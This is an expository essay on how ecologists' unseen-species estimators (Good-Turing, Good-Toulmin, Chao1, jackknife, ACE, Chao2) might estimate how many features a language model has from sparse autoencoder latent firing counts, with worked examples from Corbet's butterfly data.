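# Estimating how many features a neural network has from how often known features fire

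## What is being counted and what counts as a sample

Interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network computes by breaking its internal activity into parts a person can understand. Much of this work looks for features, which are properties of the input that the model represents internally, such as a text being in Arabic script or mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers usually take a feature to be a direction in the model's activations, the list of numbers that a layer computes for each token (a word or a piece of one). Nobody knows how many features a large language model has. Researchers have found millions with sparse autoencoders, a widely used tool for identifying features, and larger autoencoders keep revealing more.

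Ecologists trap only some of the species in a forest, and linguists find only some of the words a writer knew in the writer's books. Since the 1940s, statisticians have used how often the rare ones appear to estimate how many were missed. To apply these methods to a neural network, we have to decide what corresponds to a species and what counts as a sample, which is much less obvious for features than for butterflies.

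### Features, latents and dictionaries

A single neuron can respond to several unrelated features. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons, which works as long as few features are active at once. If that is right, the number of neurons is not a useful upper limit on the number of features.

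A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate two-layer network that researchers train on the activations of the model under study. Its encoder takes an activation vector $x$ and computes a number for each of $M$ units, with zero in place of any negative value:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Its decoder then tries to rebuild $x$ by adding up one learned direction $d_i$ per unit, each weighted by that unit's number:

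$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training minimizes the squared error between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ plus a penalty on the size of the $f_i$. The penalty keeps nearly all the $f_i$ at zero on any given token. Each unit is called a latent, and the full set of latents is called the dictionary. The dictionary's width, $M$, is usually far larger than the number of entries in $x$.

Many papers call the latents themselves "features". This is usually harmless, but it is confusing here because a latent is part of the instrument used to measure the model's features. A latent may correspond to one feature, a blend of several, or nothing in particular. *Mood Matters* (2026), a study of safety alignment that uses SAEs, warns that a learned direction need not be interpretable and that quality varies with the sparsity level and reconstruction error.

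The largest dictionaries relevant here come from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024). Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. On an average token, fewer than 300 latents were active.

A latent's firing frequency, written $p$, is the share of tokens on which it is active. In one dictionary that Bricken and colleagues plotted, the frequencies form two clusters, one around 1 token in 100,000 and the other around 1 in 10 million. Almost none of the latents in the rarer cluster were interpretable, and Bricken and colleagues suspect they are an artefact of training. This makes features harder to count, because estimates of how many are unseen rely on the rarest latents observed.

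A latent is live if it fires at least once on a large test set, and dead otherwise. Templeton and colleagues used 10 million tokens for the test and found about 2% of latents dead in the narrowest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the widest, which leaves the widest with about 12 million live latents. Whether a latent counts as dead depends on the sample, however. A latent with $p = 10^{-7}$ fires once in 10 million tokens on average. If its firings are independent, it never fires in the test with probability $(1-10^{-7})^{10^7} \approx 0.37$, so more than a third of such latents would be labelled dead. Templeton and colleagues do not make this calculation, but it follows from their definition. In real text firings cluster, which makes long gaps between them even more likely.

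### Why anyone wants a total

The motive for counting features comes largely from safety. In *Interpretability Dreams*, an informal note on the aims of Anthropic's interpretability research, Olah (2023) observes that people would like to establish claims such as "a model will never lie", but machine learning normally deals with averages over a distribution of inputs. He suggests that researchers might be able to cover all of a model's behaviour by enumerating a complete set of features, though he calls the idea vague and highly speculative. One difficulty is knowing whether a set is complete. An auditor who has inspected 12 million latents and found nothing alarming has learned a good deal if the layer holds 15 million features, but little if it holds a billion.

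Knowing the total number of features would show how many are still missing but not what they represent, so it would not be enough to make the argument work. The number missing affects which method to use as well as how confident to be. Templeton and colleagues think it quite likely that they are "orders of magnitude short" of all the features in Sonnet, and add that getting every feature in every layer with current techniques would take much more computing than training the model did. A larger computing budget could close a threefold gap, but a thousandfold gap would require a new technique.

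Templeton and colleagues do not estimate the total number of features, but Olah roughly estimated the shortfall soon afterwards, in a short piece on the "dark matter" of neural networks in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). The dictionary, which he credits with 13 million features, has features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods. Yet Claude also has information about small coffee shops in the city and can answer questions about which streets intersect. Each neighbourhood presumably has at least a hundred such businesses, streets and parks, so there should be at least a hundred times as many features, each correspondingly rarer in the data. Applying that factor to 13 million gives at least 1.3 billion features. Olah thinks the same reasoning works for people of modest fame. He also suggests that there may be "memorization features" that fire on particular remembered passages, which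 could be very numerous and extremely rare. He compares the problem to looking through a telescope, since better instruments resolve fainter stars but much of the sky may stay too faint to resolve.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic co-founder Dario Amodei gives a similar figure, a billion or more concepts in even a small model, but doesn't show how he derived it. He compares it with the "over 30 million" features found in Sonnet. That number appears to be the width of the widest dictionary, including its dead latents.

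The coffee-shop argument shows that the model contains information about far more concepts than the dictionary has dedicated latents for, but it is weaker evidence that the model has a hundred times more features. As Templeton and colleagues point out, a model can pick out a concept with a combination of broader features. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together suffice for New York City. A coffee shop could likewise be a combination of a neighbourhood, a street and a kind of business, with no feature of its own. The multiplier also comes from one sort of concept in one city, and a latent that fires on the third item of a list does not divide into a hundred more specific concepts in the same way. The figure of 1.3 billion could still be right, and Olah himself says "probably more", but it has no margin of error, and it is hard to say what observation would change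 it. A statistical estimate would start from counts in a defined sample, use assumptions that others can test, and make predictions about the next sample.

### Three things a sample can miss

"Unseen features" can refer to any of three populations, and they need separate names.

Unfired latents belong to an already trained dictionary and can fire, but have not yet done so in the test sample. That sample consists of tokens, and running more text through the model makes some of these latents fire. Unlike a trapped butterfly, which belongs to one species, a token can set off hundreds of latents. *A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models* (Ayed, Battiston and colleagues, 2019) covers observations that each belong to several species at once, and by coincidence that literature usually calls the species "features".

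Missing features are features of the model for which the dictionary has no latent. There is good evidence that they exist. Templeton and colleagues found a group of earthquake features in their two wider dictionaries with no counterpart nearby in the narrowest, and even in a one-layer model with 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues kept finding more and rarer features as they widened the dictionary. Running more test tokens can't reveal a missing feature, because it has no latent to fire. The relevant sample is instead a set of independently trained dictionaries. Each provides a list of features, like the list of species found on one expedition, which ecologists call incidence data. If a second dictionary contains mostly the same features as the first, few are missing, and if it contains mostly new ones, many are. Measuring this overlap requires a rule for when two latents from different dictionaries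 count as the same feature. The rule has to handle subdivisions, since some of the extra latents in a wide dictionary are parts of old ones. For example, a single "San Francisco" latent at a width of 1 million becomes two at 4 million and eleven at 34 million.

Unelicited features are features that the text in use never activates. The training text for the Sonnet dictionaries contained no images and none of the "Human:" and "Assistant:" formatting in which people converse with the model. Many latents respond to images and chat anyway, so a new kind of input does not necessarily bring new features. But no dictionary, however wide, could have learned a latent for a feature that the model uses only in chat. Finding such a feature requires a new kind of text, because more of the old kind would never activate it. The sample of kinds of text is also the hardest to treat statistically, because nobody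 has a list of all the kinds to draw from at random.

The answers can be far apart. Suppose a model has exactly 100 features, ten of which occur only in chat. Someone trains a dictionary on web text and gets 60 latents, each matching one feature. In a first batch of web tokens, 55 of them fire. A perfect estimate from the firing counts would be 60, five more than have fired so far, and it would still be 60 if the model had 10,000 features.

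Now someone trains a second dictionary of 60 latents on the same web text from a different random start, and 40 of its latents match latents in the first. If the second dictionary picked up features independently of the first, and each with equal chance, then the hit rate of 40 in 60 suggests that the first dictionary holds two-thirds of the features there are to find. Sixty is two-thirds of 90. That estimate is exactly right for web text and still ten short for the model, since the chat-only features affect neither the firing counts nor the overlap. (Real dictionaries do not pick with equal chance. They favour common features, so two of them agree more than they should and the total comes out too low.)

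The widest Sonnet dictionary has about 34 million latents, of which about 12 million are live. Any sensible estimate from tokens must fall between those two figures, however many features the model has, so it can neither support nor contradict a total of 1.3 billion.

### Frequency counts

For any sample, the estimators start from the same counts, where $f_1$ is the number of species seen exactly once, $f_2$ is the number seen exactly twice, and so on. The unknown is $f_0$, the number of species never seen. Here is an invented dictionary of ten latents after a test on 1,000 tokens.

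| Latent | Tokens on which it fires | Adds one to |
|---|---|---|
| A | 212 | $f_{212}$ |
| B | 40 | $f_{40}$ |
| C | 9 | $f_9$ |
| D | 3 | $f_3$ |
| E | 2 | $f_2$ |
| F | 2 | $f_2$ |
| G | 1 | $f_1$ |
| H | 1 | $f_1$ |
| I | 1 | $f_1$ |
| J | 0 | $f_0$, if it can fire at all |

So $f_1 = 3$, $f_2 = 2$, and nine latents have fired. Species seen exactly once are also called singletons, the term used in *Estimating the Shannon Entropy Using the Pitman--Yor Process* (2026), and they provide much of the information about unseen latents. Latent A would have fired in almost any sample, so its 212 firings provide almost no information about how many latents remain unseen. Latent G could easily not have fired. Its observed frequency is 1 in 1,000, but a latent ten times rarer would still have about a 10% chance of firing at least once in this test, so a few singletons may indicate a larger number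 of equally rare latents that happened not to fire. The classical estimators use this reasoning to estimate $f_0$.

A dictionary lists all its latents in advance, so J has a row even though it never fired in the test. Ecology has no equivalent, because a species that nobody has caught is not recorded. We can't tell from the zero count whether J would fire in a longer test or is permanently dead.

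The same notation works when each dictionary is treated as a sample. In the example with two dictionaries of 60 features each, 40 features appeared in both and another 20 appeared only in each one, so $f_2 = 40$ and $f_1 = 40$. For web text, the true $f_0$, the number of features in neither dictionary, is 10.

All of this assumes that features are countable, meaning that there is some idealized set of them that an unlimited dictionary would return, as Bricken and colleagues conjecture. But some features may be continuous, so that a model represents midnight on Tuesday, for example, as a point between Tuesday and Wednesday. If so, one could call every point between them a feature, and the set of potential features would be infinite, as Olah notes in a companion piece in the same Anthropic updates.

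## The classical estimators of unseen species

Statisticians use frequency counts to estimate the chance that the next individual caught will belong to a new species, the number of new species that a further sample would contain, and the total number of species. The chance is fairly easy to estimate, but the total is much harder because it includes species so rare that the sample contains almost no evidence of them.

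The formulas below apply to the simplest kind of sampling, in which each draw yields one individual of one species, independently of the other draws, from a population that stays the same. A token can activate hundreds of latents at once, so the formulas need some adapting before they apply to a dictionary.

The usual worked example is a collection of butterflies. In the early 1940s the naturalist Alexander Steven Corbet spent two years trapping them in Malaya. Fisher, Corbet and Williams (1943), in *The Relation Between the Number of Species and the Number of Individuals*, put his catch at 620 species. For the 501 species with 24 specimens or fewer, the counts $f_1$ to $f_{24}$ are:

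118, 74, 44, 24, 29, 22, 20, 19, 20, 15, 12, 14, 6, 12, 6, 9, 9, 6, 10, 10, 11, 5, 3, 3

Corbet caught 118 species once and 74 twice. Another 119 species have no reliable counts, because he stopped collecting every specimen of a species once he had 24.

### Good–Turing: the chance that the next draw is new

The missing mass is the combined probability of all the species not yet seen, which is also the chance that the next individual belongs to a new one. I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German ciphers during the Second World War, published a way to estimate it in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters* (1953) and acknowledged Turing's part in the work. The estimate is

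$$\hat{M}_0 = \frac{f_1}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of individuals in the sample.

The estimate works because an individual's species is absent from the other $n-1$ individuals only if that individual is the species' sole member in the sample. This is true of $f_1$ of the $n$ individuals, so the species of a randomly chosen individual would be new to the rest with probability $f_1/n$. Strictly, $f_1/n$ estimates the missing mass after $n-1$ draws, but one more draw makes very little difference. Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, cite a proof that the resulting bias is at most $2/(n+1)$. Random error matters more, and it shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$.

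For Corbet's butterflies, $n$ is hard to determine. The documentation for *corbet*, a version of the data packaged for the R statistics language, gives 9,031 individuals, which makes the missing mass 118/9,031, or about 1.3%. But Corbet passed over some specimens of the common species, so he saw more butterflies than this count includes, and the chance that the next one he saw would belong to a species new to him was probably lower than 1.3%.

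The missing mass does not determine the number of unseen species. The 1.3% could consist of 94 species that each make up about 1 in 7,200 of the butterflies, or a million species at about 1 in 77 million each. The Good–Turing estimate is the same in both cases, and correct. For a dictionary of features, a small missing mass would mean that unseen features rarely matter on typical text, even if there were a billion of them.

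The same argument works for species already seen. The removed individual has exactly $r$ companions of its own species when that species appears $r+1$ times in the full sample, and there are $(r+1)f_{r+1}$ such individuals. Sharing their probability equally among the $f_r$ species seen $r$ times gives each of them an estimated probability of $r^*/n$, where

$$r^* = \frac{(r+1)\,f_{r+1}}{f_r}$$

This is meant to replace the obvious estimate $r/n$, which Good considered poor when $r$ is small. With raw counts, though, the formula gives erratic results. Corbet's species seen four times get an adjusted count of $5 \times 29/24 \approx 6.0$, while those seen five times get only $6 \times 22/29 \approx 4.6$. Those seen 13 times get 28, just because $f_{13} = 6$ and $f_{14} = 12$.

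Good therefore used smoothed counts. Gale and Sampson's simple method, in *Good–Turing Frequency Estimation Without Tears*, keeps the raw values for small $r$ and switches to a straight line, fitted to the logarithms of the counts, once those values become erratic. Fisher's fitted curve for the butterflies, described below, also smooths out the erratic values, giving adjusted counts of 4.0, 5.0 and 13.0 for $r$ = 4, 5 and 13. The missing mass needs less smoothing because it depends only on $f_1$, which is usually the largest count. A count of 118 has a random error of about 9%.

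Lee and Böhme found exactly how far Good–Turing is from the truth on average. Writing $E[\cdot]$ for an average over repeated samples and $p_x$ for the probability of species $x$, they show that

$$E[M_0] = \frac{E[f_1]}{n} - \frac{E[f_2]}{\binom{n}{2}} + \frac{E[f_3]}{\binom{n}{3}} - \dots \pm \sum_x p_x^{\,n+1}$$

The Good–Turing estimator is the first term. Every term except the last depends only on the expected counts, and the last shrinks exponentially with sample size, so the expected missing mass depends almost entirely on how often the seen species appear. For Corbet's butterflies, the second term is about 1/7,000 of the first, so correcting for it is pointless. Lee and Böhme tested an estimator that uses every term but the last. It was far less biased than Good–Turing but about as inaccurate, because nearly all the error comes from chance variation in the counts.

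They then looked for estimators with less chance variation. The equation above can be written in many algebraically equivalent forms, each of which suggests a different estimator. A genetic algorithm searches these for the one with the lowest estimated error on the sample. On artificial populations of 200 species, the average squared error fell to 74% of Good–Turing's with 100 draws and 84% with 400. When all the species were equally common, the typical error with 100 draws fell from 5.8 percentage points to 4.5, on a true missing mass of about 61%. The exception was a population following Zipf's law, in which a few species are very common and many are rare. With 100 draws from that population, the new estimator was on average slightly worse than Good–Turing.

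The preprint claims an improvement in over 96% of runs with at least as many draws as species, and the version published in 2025 lowers this to 93%. In both, the squared error is about 80% of Good–Turing's, so the typical error is about a tenth smaller. The gain is useful, but it won't help much with features, whose frequencies may well resemble the difficult case. Even a better estimate of the missing mass would not determine how many species share it.

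### Good–Toulmin: new species in a further sample

Corbet wanted to know how many new species he would find if he went back to Malaya for another two years. In 1956, Good and George Toulmin gave a general answer for a further sample $t$ times as large as the first:

$$\hat{U}(t) = t f_1 - t^2 f_2 + t^3 f_3 - t^4 f_4 + \dots$$

It looks strange that species caught twice should lower the forecast and species caught three times should raise it. The derivation is short, however, and Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2016), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, set it out. Suppose that species $x$ turns up $\lambda_x$ times on average in a sample like the first, and that its actual count follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for independent rare events. The chance of seeing it exactly $i$ times is then $e^{-\lambda_x}\lambda_x^i/i!$, and adding this up over all species gives

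$$E[f_i] = \sum_x e^{-\lambda_x}\frac{\lambda_x^i}{i!}$$

A species counts as new in the second sample if it was absent from the first, which has probability $e^{-\lambda_x}$, and present in the second, which has probability $1-e^{-t\lambda_x}$. The expected number of new species is therefore

$$E[U] = \sum_x e^{-\lambda_x}\left(1-e^{-t\lambda_x}\right) = \sum_x e^{-\lambda_x}\left(t\lambda_x - \frac{t^2\lambda_x^2}{2!} + \frac{t^3\lambda_x^3}{3!} - \dots\right)$$

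The second step uses the standard power series for the exponential. Multiplying each term in the brackets by $e^{-\lambda_x}$ and summing over species gives a power of $t$ times one of the expected counts, so the unknown $\lambda_x$ disappear. The result is correct on average whatever the frequencies of the species. When the further sample is a single draw, $t = 1/n$, and the first term is Good–Turing's $f_1/n$.

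For a second expedition of equal length, $t=1$ and the estimate is $118-74+44-24+\dots$. Stopping at $f_{15}$, as Orlitsky and colleagues do, gives 75. Continuing to $f_{24}$ also gives 75, although the running total ranges from 66 to 80 between those two terms.

Fisher used a different method in the 1943 paper, though a popular version of the story credits him with this number. He fitted the counts with a curve called the logarithmic series, $f_i = \alpha x^i/i$, where $x$ is slightly below 1 and $\alpha$ is about 135 for Corbet's butterflies. Under this curve, every doubling of a large sample adds the same number of species, $\alpha \ln 2$, or about 94 for these butterflies.

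The difference between 75 and 94 looks less serious with a margin of error attached. Until recently nobody had a well-founded way to calculate one for Good–Toulmin, and practitioners simulated further sampling from an estimated population instead. Eriksson (2026), in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, proves that for $t \le 1$ and a large enough sample the forecast error is approximately normal, with a variance that one can estimate from the same counts:

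$$\hat{V} = \sum_{i} t^{2i} f_i + \hat{U}(t)$$

At $t=1$ the sum is the number of species seen, 620, so the variance for the butterflies is 695 and the standard deviation is about 26. A 95% prediction interval is 23 to 127 new species. The 620 includes the common species, but the estimate of 75 leaves out their terms. Leaving them out of the variance too narrows the interval to 28 to 122. For one more year of trapping, $t = 0.5$, the forecast is 45 new species, with an interval of 28 to 63. The shorter forecast is more precise because the powers of $t$ shrink quickly, so the estimate depends mainly on the first few counts.

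Eriksson also shows that there is limited room to improve on Good–Toulmin in this range. For a sample of average size $n$, its worst-case mean squared error over all populations is $t(1+t)n$, and no estimator can guarantee less than $tn$. Good–Toulmin's worst-case error is therefore within a factor of $1+t$ of the best possible, a factor of at most 2 when $t \le 1$.

A forecast should ideally have two properties. If two expeditions visit places with no species in common, the forecast from their pooled counts should equal the sum of their separate forecasts. The rule should also depend on the ratio $t$ between the two samples but not separately on how long the first sample lasted. Eriksson proves that every estimator with both properties, other than Good–Toulmin, has a worst-case squared error that grows as $n^2$, which is no slower than the error from always predicting zero new species.

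These guarantees account for random variation in sampling, but not for a change in what is being sampled. Fisher's co-author Williams ran a light trap for moths at Rothamsted, an agricultural research station in England, and caught 240 species among 15,609 individuals over four years. He calculated that the same number of moths caught in a single year would have included only about 226 species. The extra species appeared because conditions differed from year to year. Text from a new source could add features to a sample in the same way.

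The formula fails when $t$ is greater than 1. A species caught $i$ times contributes $t^i$ to the forecast, with a plus sign if $i$ is odd and a minus sign if it is even. With $t=2$, a species caught 23 times adds about 8 million to the forecast, while one caught 24 times subtracts about 17 million. These contributions would cancel on average over many hypothetical expeditions, but Corbet's data come from only one. With his 24 counts and $t=2$, the formula predicts about minus 29 million new species.

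Cutting the series short does not fix the problem, because the answer depends heavily on where one stops. Orlitsky and colleagues propose stopping at a random point and averaging the results over the possible stopping points. Successive partial sums tend to err in opposite directions, so the average is much better than any of them. Their preferred version draws the stopping point from a binomial distribution with success probability $2/(t+2)$ and a number of trials that grows slowly with the sample size. For Corbet's data at $t=2$, the stopping point is the number of heads in five tosses of a fair coin.

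| Terms kept | Partial sum | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/32 |
| 1 | 236 | 5/32 |
| 2 | −60 | 10/32 |
| 3 | 292 | 10/32 |
| 4 | −92 | 5/32 |
| 5 | 836 | 1/32 |

The weighted average is 121 new species in another four years. Bradley Efron and Ronald Thisted devised an older smoothing rule to estimate Shakespeare's vocabulary. It is the same procedure with a different binomial distribution, and it gives 136. Fisher's logarithmic series gives 149. All three estimates are believable, unlike the earlier minus 29 million, but the highest is more than 20% above the lowest, even though four years is only one step beyond the range where the original formula works.

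Orlitsky and colleagues prove that smoothing can give accurate forecasts for values of $t$ up to a multiple of $\log n$, and that no method can forecast accurately beyond this range for every population. The logarithm grows slowly, so a sample a thousand times larger extends the range only a little. Eriksson uses numerical optimization to choose the weights on $f_1, f_2, \dots$ that minimize a bound on the worst-case error, which improves on smoothing within this range. He reports substantially better results on several real data sets with many rare species, which is encouraging for features. Forecasts beyond this range require an assumption about how the frequencies of the rarest species are distributed.

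### Chao1: a lower bound on the total

A forecast for an unlimited further sample would give $f_0$, the number of species not yet seen, but none of the formulas above can reach that far. In 1984 Anne Chao took a different approach and asked how small $f_0$ could be, given $f_1$ and $f_2$. Her answer, which ecologists call Chao1, is

$$f_0 \ge \frac{f_1^2}{2 f_2}$$

The inequality holds for expected counts, and it follows from the Poisson formula given earlier. The first three expected counts are

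$$E[f_0] = \sum_x e^{-\lambda_x}, \qquad E[f_1] = \sum_x \lambda_x e^{-\lambda_x}, \qquad 2E[f_2] = \sum_x \lambda_x^2 e^{-\lambda_x}$$

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that $\left(\sum a_x b_x\right)^2 \le \sum a_x^2 \sum b_x^2$ for any two lists of numbers. Setting $a_x = e^{-\lambda_x/2}$ and $b_x = \lambda_x e^{-\lambda_x/2}$ makes the left side $E[f_1]^2$ and the right side $E[f_0] \times 2E[f_2]$. Dividing by $2E[f_2]$ gives Chao's bound.

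Cauchy–Schwarz becomes an equality only when $b_x$ is the same multiple of $a_x$ for every species. Here that multiple is $\lambda_x$, so every species would have to be equally common. But common species add almost nothing to any of the three sums, because their $e^{-\lambda_x}$ is nearly zero. In practice, the bound is therefore exact when all the rare species are equally rare. Any variation among them makes the true number of unseen species larger than Chao1.

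For Corbet's butterflies the bound is $118^2/(2 \times 74) \approx 94$ unseen species, or 714 in all. When the number of draws is fixed in advance, the formula has an extra factor of $(n-1)/n$, which makes no visible difference here. A bias-corrected form,

$$\hat{f}_0 = \frac{f_1(f_1-1)}{2(f_2+1)}$$

gives 92. It is more useful in small samples, where dividing by a small and noisy $f_2$ tends to push the result up, and where $f_2$ can be zero.

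The 94 is only a lower bound on the number of unseen species. The smoothed forecasts for another four years of trapping are higher, at 121 and 136 new species. Williams's moths allow a rough check against records from outside the sample. His trap caught 35 species once and 11 twice, so Chao1 gives at least 56 unseen species and a total of at least 296. Naturalists had recorded 461 species from those families in the surrounding county of Hertfordshire. Some of them presumably lived in habitats far from the trap, so 461 is not quite the right target, but little in the trap's counts suggested a total near it.

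An invented population shows how far the bound can fall below the truth. Suppose 100 species each appear once on average in a sample of about 100 individuals. The expected counts are $f_1 = 36.8$ and $f_2 = 18.4$, and Chao1 estimates 36.8 unseen species, which is correct. If we add 10,000 very rare species, each appearing 0.001 times on average, about 10 of them will appear, nearly always as singletons. The sample grows to about 110 individuals, $f_1$ rises to 46.8 and $f_2$ barely changes. Chao1 rises only to 59, although about 10,027 species are now unseen.

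No formula based on the counts alone can give an upper bound on the number of species, because any sample is compatible with an unlimited number of species too rare to have shown up in it. Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2014), in *Improved Nonparametric Lower Bound of Species Richness*, accept this and argue that an accurate lower bound is more useful than an inaccurate estimate of the total. They propose a tighter bound that also uses the numbers of species seen three times and four times.

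Chao1 can still be too high in a particular sample, because the inequality concerns expected counts and chance may produce an unusually large $f_1$ or small $f_2$. Chao1 also counts every singleton as a real species. If some of the latents that fire once are artefacts of training, as Bricken and colleagues suspect of the rarest cluster in their dictionary, they inflate $f_1$ just as rare real features would. Chao1 would then be a lower bound on latents of all kinds and might exceed the number of real features that remain unseen.

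### The jackknife and ACE

Two other estimators are common in ecology, and both aim at the total itself instead of a bound on it.

The jackknife is a general statistical method for reducing bias by leaving out parts of the data. Suppose that the number of species seen, $S_{obs}$, falls short of the true total by an amount proportional to $1/n$. Leaving out one individual reduces the number of species seen only when that individual is a singleton, so on average the number falls by $f_1/n$. Working backwards from that small loss to the full shortfall gives

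$$\hat{S} = S_{obs} + \frac{n-1}{n} f_1$$

For large samples, the first-order jackknife adds $f_1$ to the number of species seen, which makes 738 species of butterfly. A second-order version allows for a $1/n^2$ term in the shortfall and adds approximately $2f_1 - f_2$, for a total of 782. The method starts by assuming that the shortfall is proportional to $1/n$, but the true shortfall depends on how many rare species there are and need not follow that pattern. Since $f_1$ can't exceed $S_{obs}$, the first-order jackknife can at most double the number of species seen, however many there are. Applied to a sample of features, it could not detect a hundredfold gap like the one Olah suggests.

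The abundance-based coverage estimator (ACE) starts from Good–Turing. It sets aside the $S_{abund}$ species seen more than 10 times, on the grounds that they reveal nothing about the unseen ones, and works with the remaining $S_{rare}$ species and their $n_{rare}$ individuals. Good–Turing gives the coverage of this group, meaning the share of its probability that belongs to species already seen:

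$$C = 1 - \frac{f_1}{n_{rare}}$$

If all the rare species were equally common, covering a share $C$ of their probability would mean having seen a share $C$ of the species, and their total number would be $S_{rare}/C$. ACE then adds a correction for unequal frequencies:

$$\hat{S} = S_{abund} + \frac{S_{rare}}{C} + \frac{f_1}{C}\gamma^2$$

$$\gamma^2 = \max\left(\frac{S_{rare}}{C} \cdot \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{10} i(i-1) f_i}{n_{rare}(n_{rare}-1)} - 1,\; 0\right)$$

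The quantity $\gamma^2$ measures how much the frequencies vary relative to their average. Corbet caught 385 species 10 times or fewer, for a total of 1,393 individuals, so $C$ is 0.915 and $\gamma^2$ is 0.44. The estimated total is about 712 species, two fewer than Chao1 (the terms, rounded individually, are $235 + 421 + 57$).

Here are the estimates of $f_0$ for the butterflies and for the invented population with 10,000 very rare species. The jackknife figures use the large-sample formulas.

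| Estimator | Corbet's butterflies | Invented population (true $f_0$ about 10,027) |
|---|---|---|
| Chao1 | 94 | 59 |
| Chao1, bias-corrected | 92 | 55 |
| First-order jackknife | 118 | 47 |
| Second-order jackknife | 162 | 75 |
| ACE | 92 | 59 |

Chao1 and ACE agree closely in both columns, but this is poor evidence that either is right, since both are calculated from the same low counts. In the invented population, both estimates are too small by a factor of 170. ACE's correction for unequal frequencies does not help, because the 10 or so very rare species that appeared look just like the other singletons.

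Good–Toulmin works well on the same population. A second sample of equal size would contain about 33 new species on average, 10 of them from the very rare group, and the formula gives 33 when supplied with the expected counts. A sample would have to be about a thousand times larger to include most of the 10,000 very rare species.

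## Adapting the estimators to features that fire together

In ecology, a trap or a timed survey often yields a list of the species present instead of one individual, much as one token can activate many features. Ecologists' estimators for such lists look almost the same as the classical ones and allow any number of species per draw, which suits tokens well. But they also assume that the draws are independent, and neighbouring tokens come from the same text.

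### The Bernoulli product model

The usual model for lists treats every token as a separate coin toss for every feature. Feature $i$ fires with probability $p_i$, regardless of what it did on other tokens and of which other features are firing. Its number of firings in $n$ tokens, $X_i$, then follows a binomial distribution:

$$P(X_i = r) = \binom{n}{r}\, p_i^{\,r}\,(1-p_i)^{n-r}$$

For a rare feature this is almost exactly the Poisson distribution behind the classical formulas, with $\lambda_i = np_i$. The main difference is that the probabilities no longer sum to 1. Their sum, $W = \sum_i p_i$, is the average number of features active on a token. The invented dictionary of ten latents had 271 firings on 1,000 tokens, so its $W$ is about 0.27. For the Sonnet dictionaries, $W$ is a little under 300.

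The missing mass $M_n$ is still the sum of $p_i$ over the features not yet seen, but it is now the expected number of new features on the next token, so it can be larger than 1. Ayed and colleagues show that the Good–Turing formula $f_1/n$ estimates this number. The ten-latent dictionary had three singletons, so the next token should activate 0.003 new latents on average, or about one every 330 tokens. Dividing this rate by $W$ gives the share of all firings that come from unseen latents, which is 3/271, or about 1.1%.

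The jackknife shows why the formula still works. If we leave out one token, we lose the features that fired only on that token. On average this is $f_1/n$ features, as in the classical case, which is also the average number of new features a token adds when it comes last.

The same estimate has a Bayesian derivation. It starts from a prior distribution over the whole collection of $p_i$, called a three-parameter beta process, in which $\vartheta$ scales the number of features and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ control how their frequencies are spread. Given the data, the expected missing mass is

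$$\vartheta\,\frac{\Gamma(n+\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(n+\beta+1)}$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, a continuous version of the factorial. The method is "empirical" Bayes because Ayed and colleagues estimate $\vartheta$ from the sample, as $f_1\,\Gamma(n+\beta+1)/\big(n\,\Gamma(n+\alpha+\beta)\big)$. Substituting this cancels everything except $f_1/n$. Two people who disagree about $\alpha$, and so about how many very rare features there are, would still make the same prediction for the next token.

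Ayed and colleagues also prove a limit on the error:

$$E\left[\left(\frac{f_1}{n} - M_n\right)^2\right] \le \frac{W^2}{n^2} + \frac{2n+1}{n(n+1)}\,W$$

For large samples the right side is about $2W/n$. No estimator can guarantee less than about $2W/(27n)$, so a better formula could improve the constant but not the rate. The error grows with $W$ because estimating the missing mass for $W$ features per token is like adding the answers to $W$ unrelated estimation problems. With $W = 300$ and 10 million tokens, the typical error is at most 0.008 new latents per token. But this is a worst case, and the proof implies a variance of only about $(f_1 + 2f_2)/n^2$. If those tokens gave 100,000 singletons and 50,000 latents seen twice, the estimate would be 0.01 new latents per token with a standard error of 0.00004, assuming independence.

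They tested the estimator on an artificial population of 100,000 features in which the $j$-th most common is active on a draw with probability $1/j$. After 1,000 draws, the missing mass averaged 4.04 and the estimate averaged 4.03, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.70 to 4.48. About 12 features are active on each draw, so about a third of those had not appeared before.

A small absolute error is a fairly lenient standard here, because the missing mass shrinks towards zero as the sample grows, so an estimator that always returned zero would eventually meet it. Ayed, Battiston and colleagues (2019), in *Consistent estimation of the missing mass for feature models*, therefore ask whether the ratio of the estimate to the truth approaches 1. They prove that no estimator achieves this for every set of $p_i$. In the populations they use for the proof, frequencies fall so steeply that a sample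 of any size contains only about one singleton on average. Whatever features the sample contains, the missing mass then approximately follows an exponential distribution with mean $1/(n+1)$. Its standard deviation is as large as its mean, so more data never reduces the relative uncertainty.

The ratio for $f_1/n$ does approach 1 when the frequencies follow a power law with a tail index $\sigma$ between 0 and 1. $f_1$ then keeps growing roughly as $n^\sigma$, and its relative random error shrinks. A dictionary has a finite number of latents, so it can follow such a law only until the sample is large enough for even the rarest to fire. But a sample with many thousands of singletons is at least very unlike samples from the populations in the impossibility proof.

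### Chao2

Chao extended her lower bound to lists in 1987, and ecologists call this version Chao2. For $n$ sampling units it is

$$\hat{S} = S_{obs} + \frac{n-1}{n}\,\frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}$$

where $f_1$ and $f_2$ now count the species present in exactly one unit and exactly two units. It does not matter how many individuals of a species a unit contains. If $f_2 = 0$, the fraction $f_1^2/(2f_2)$ becomes $f_1(f_1-1)/2$.

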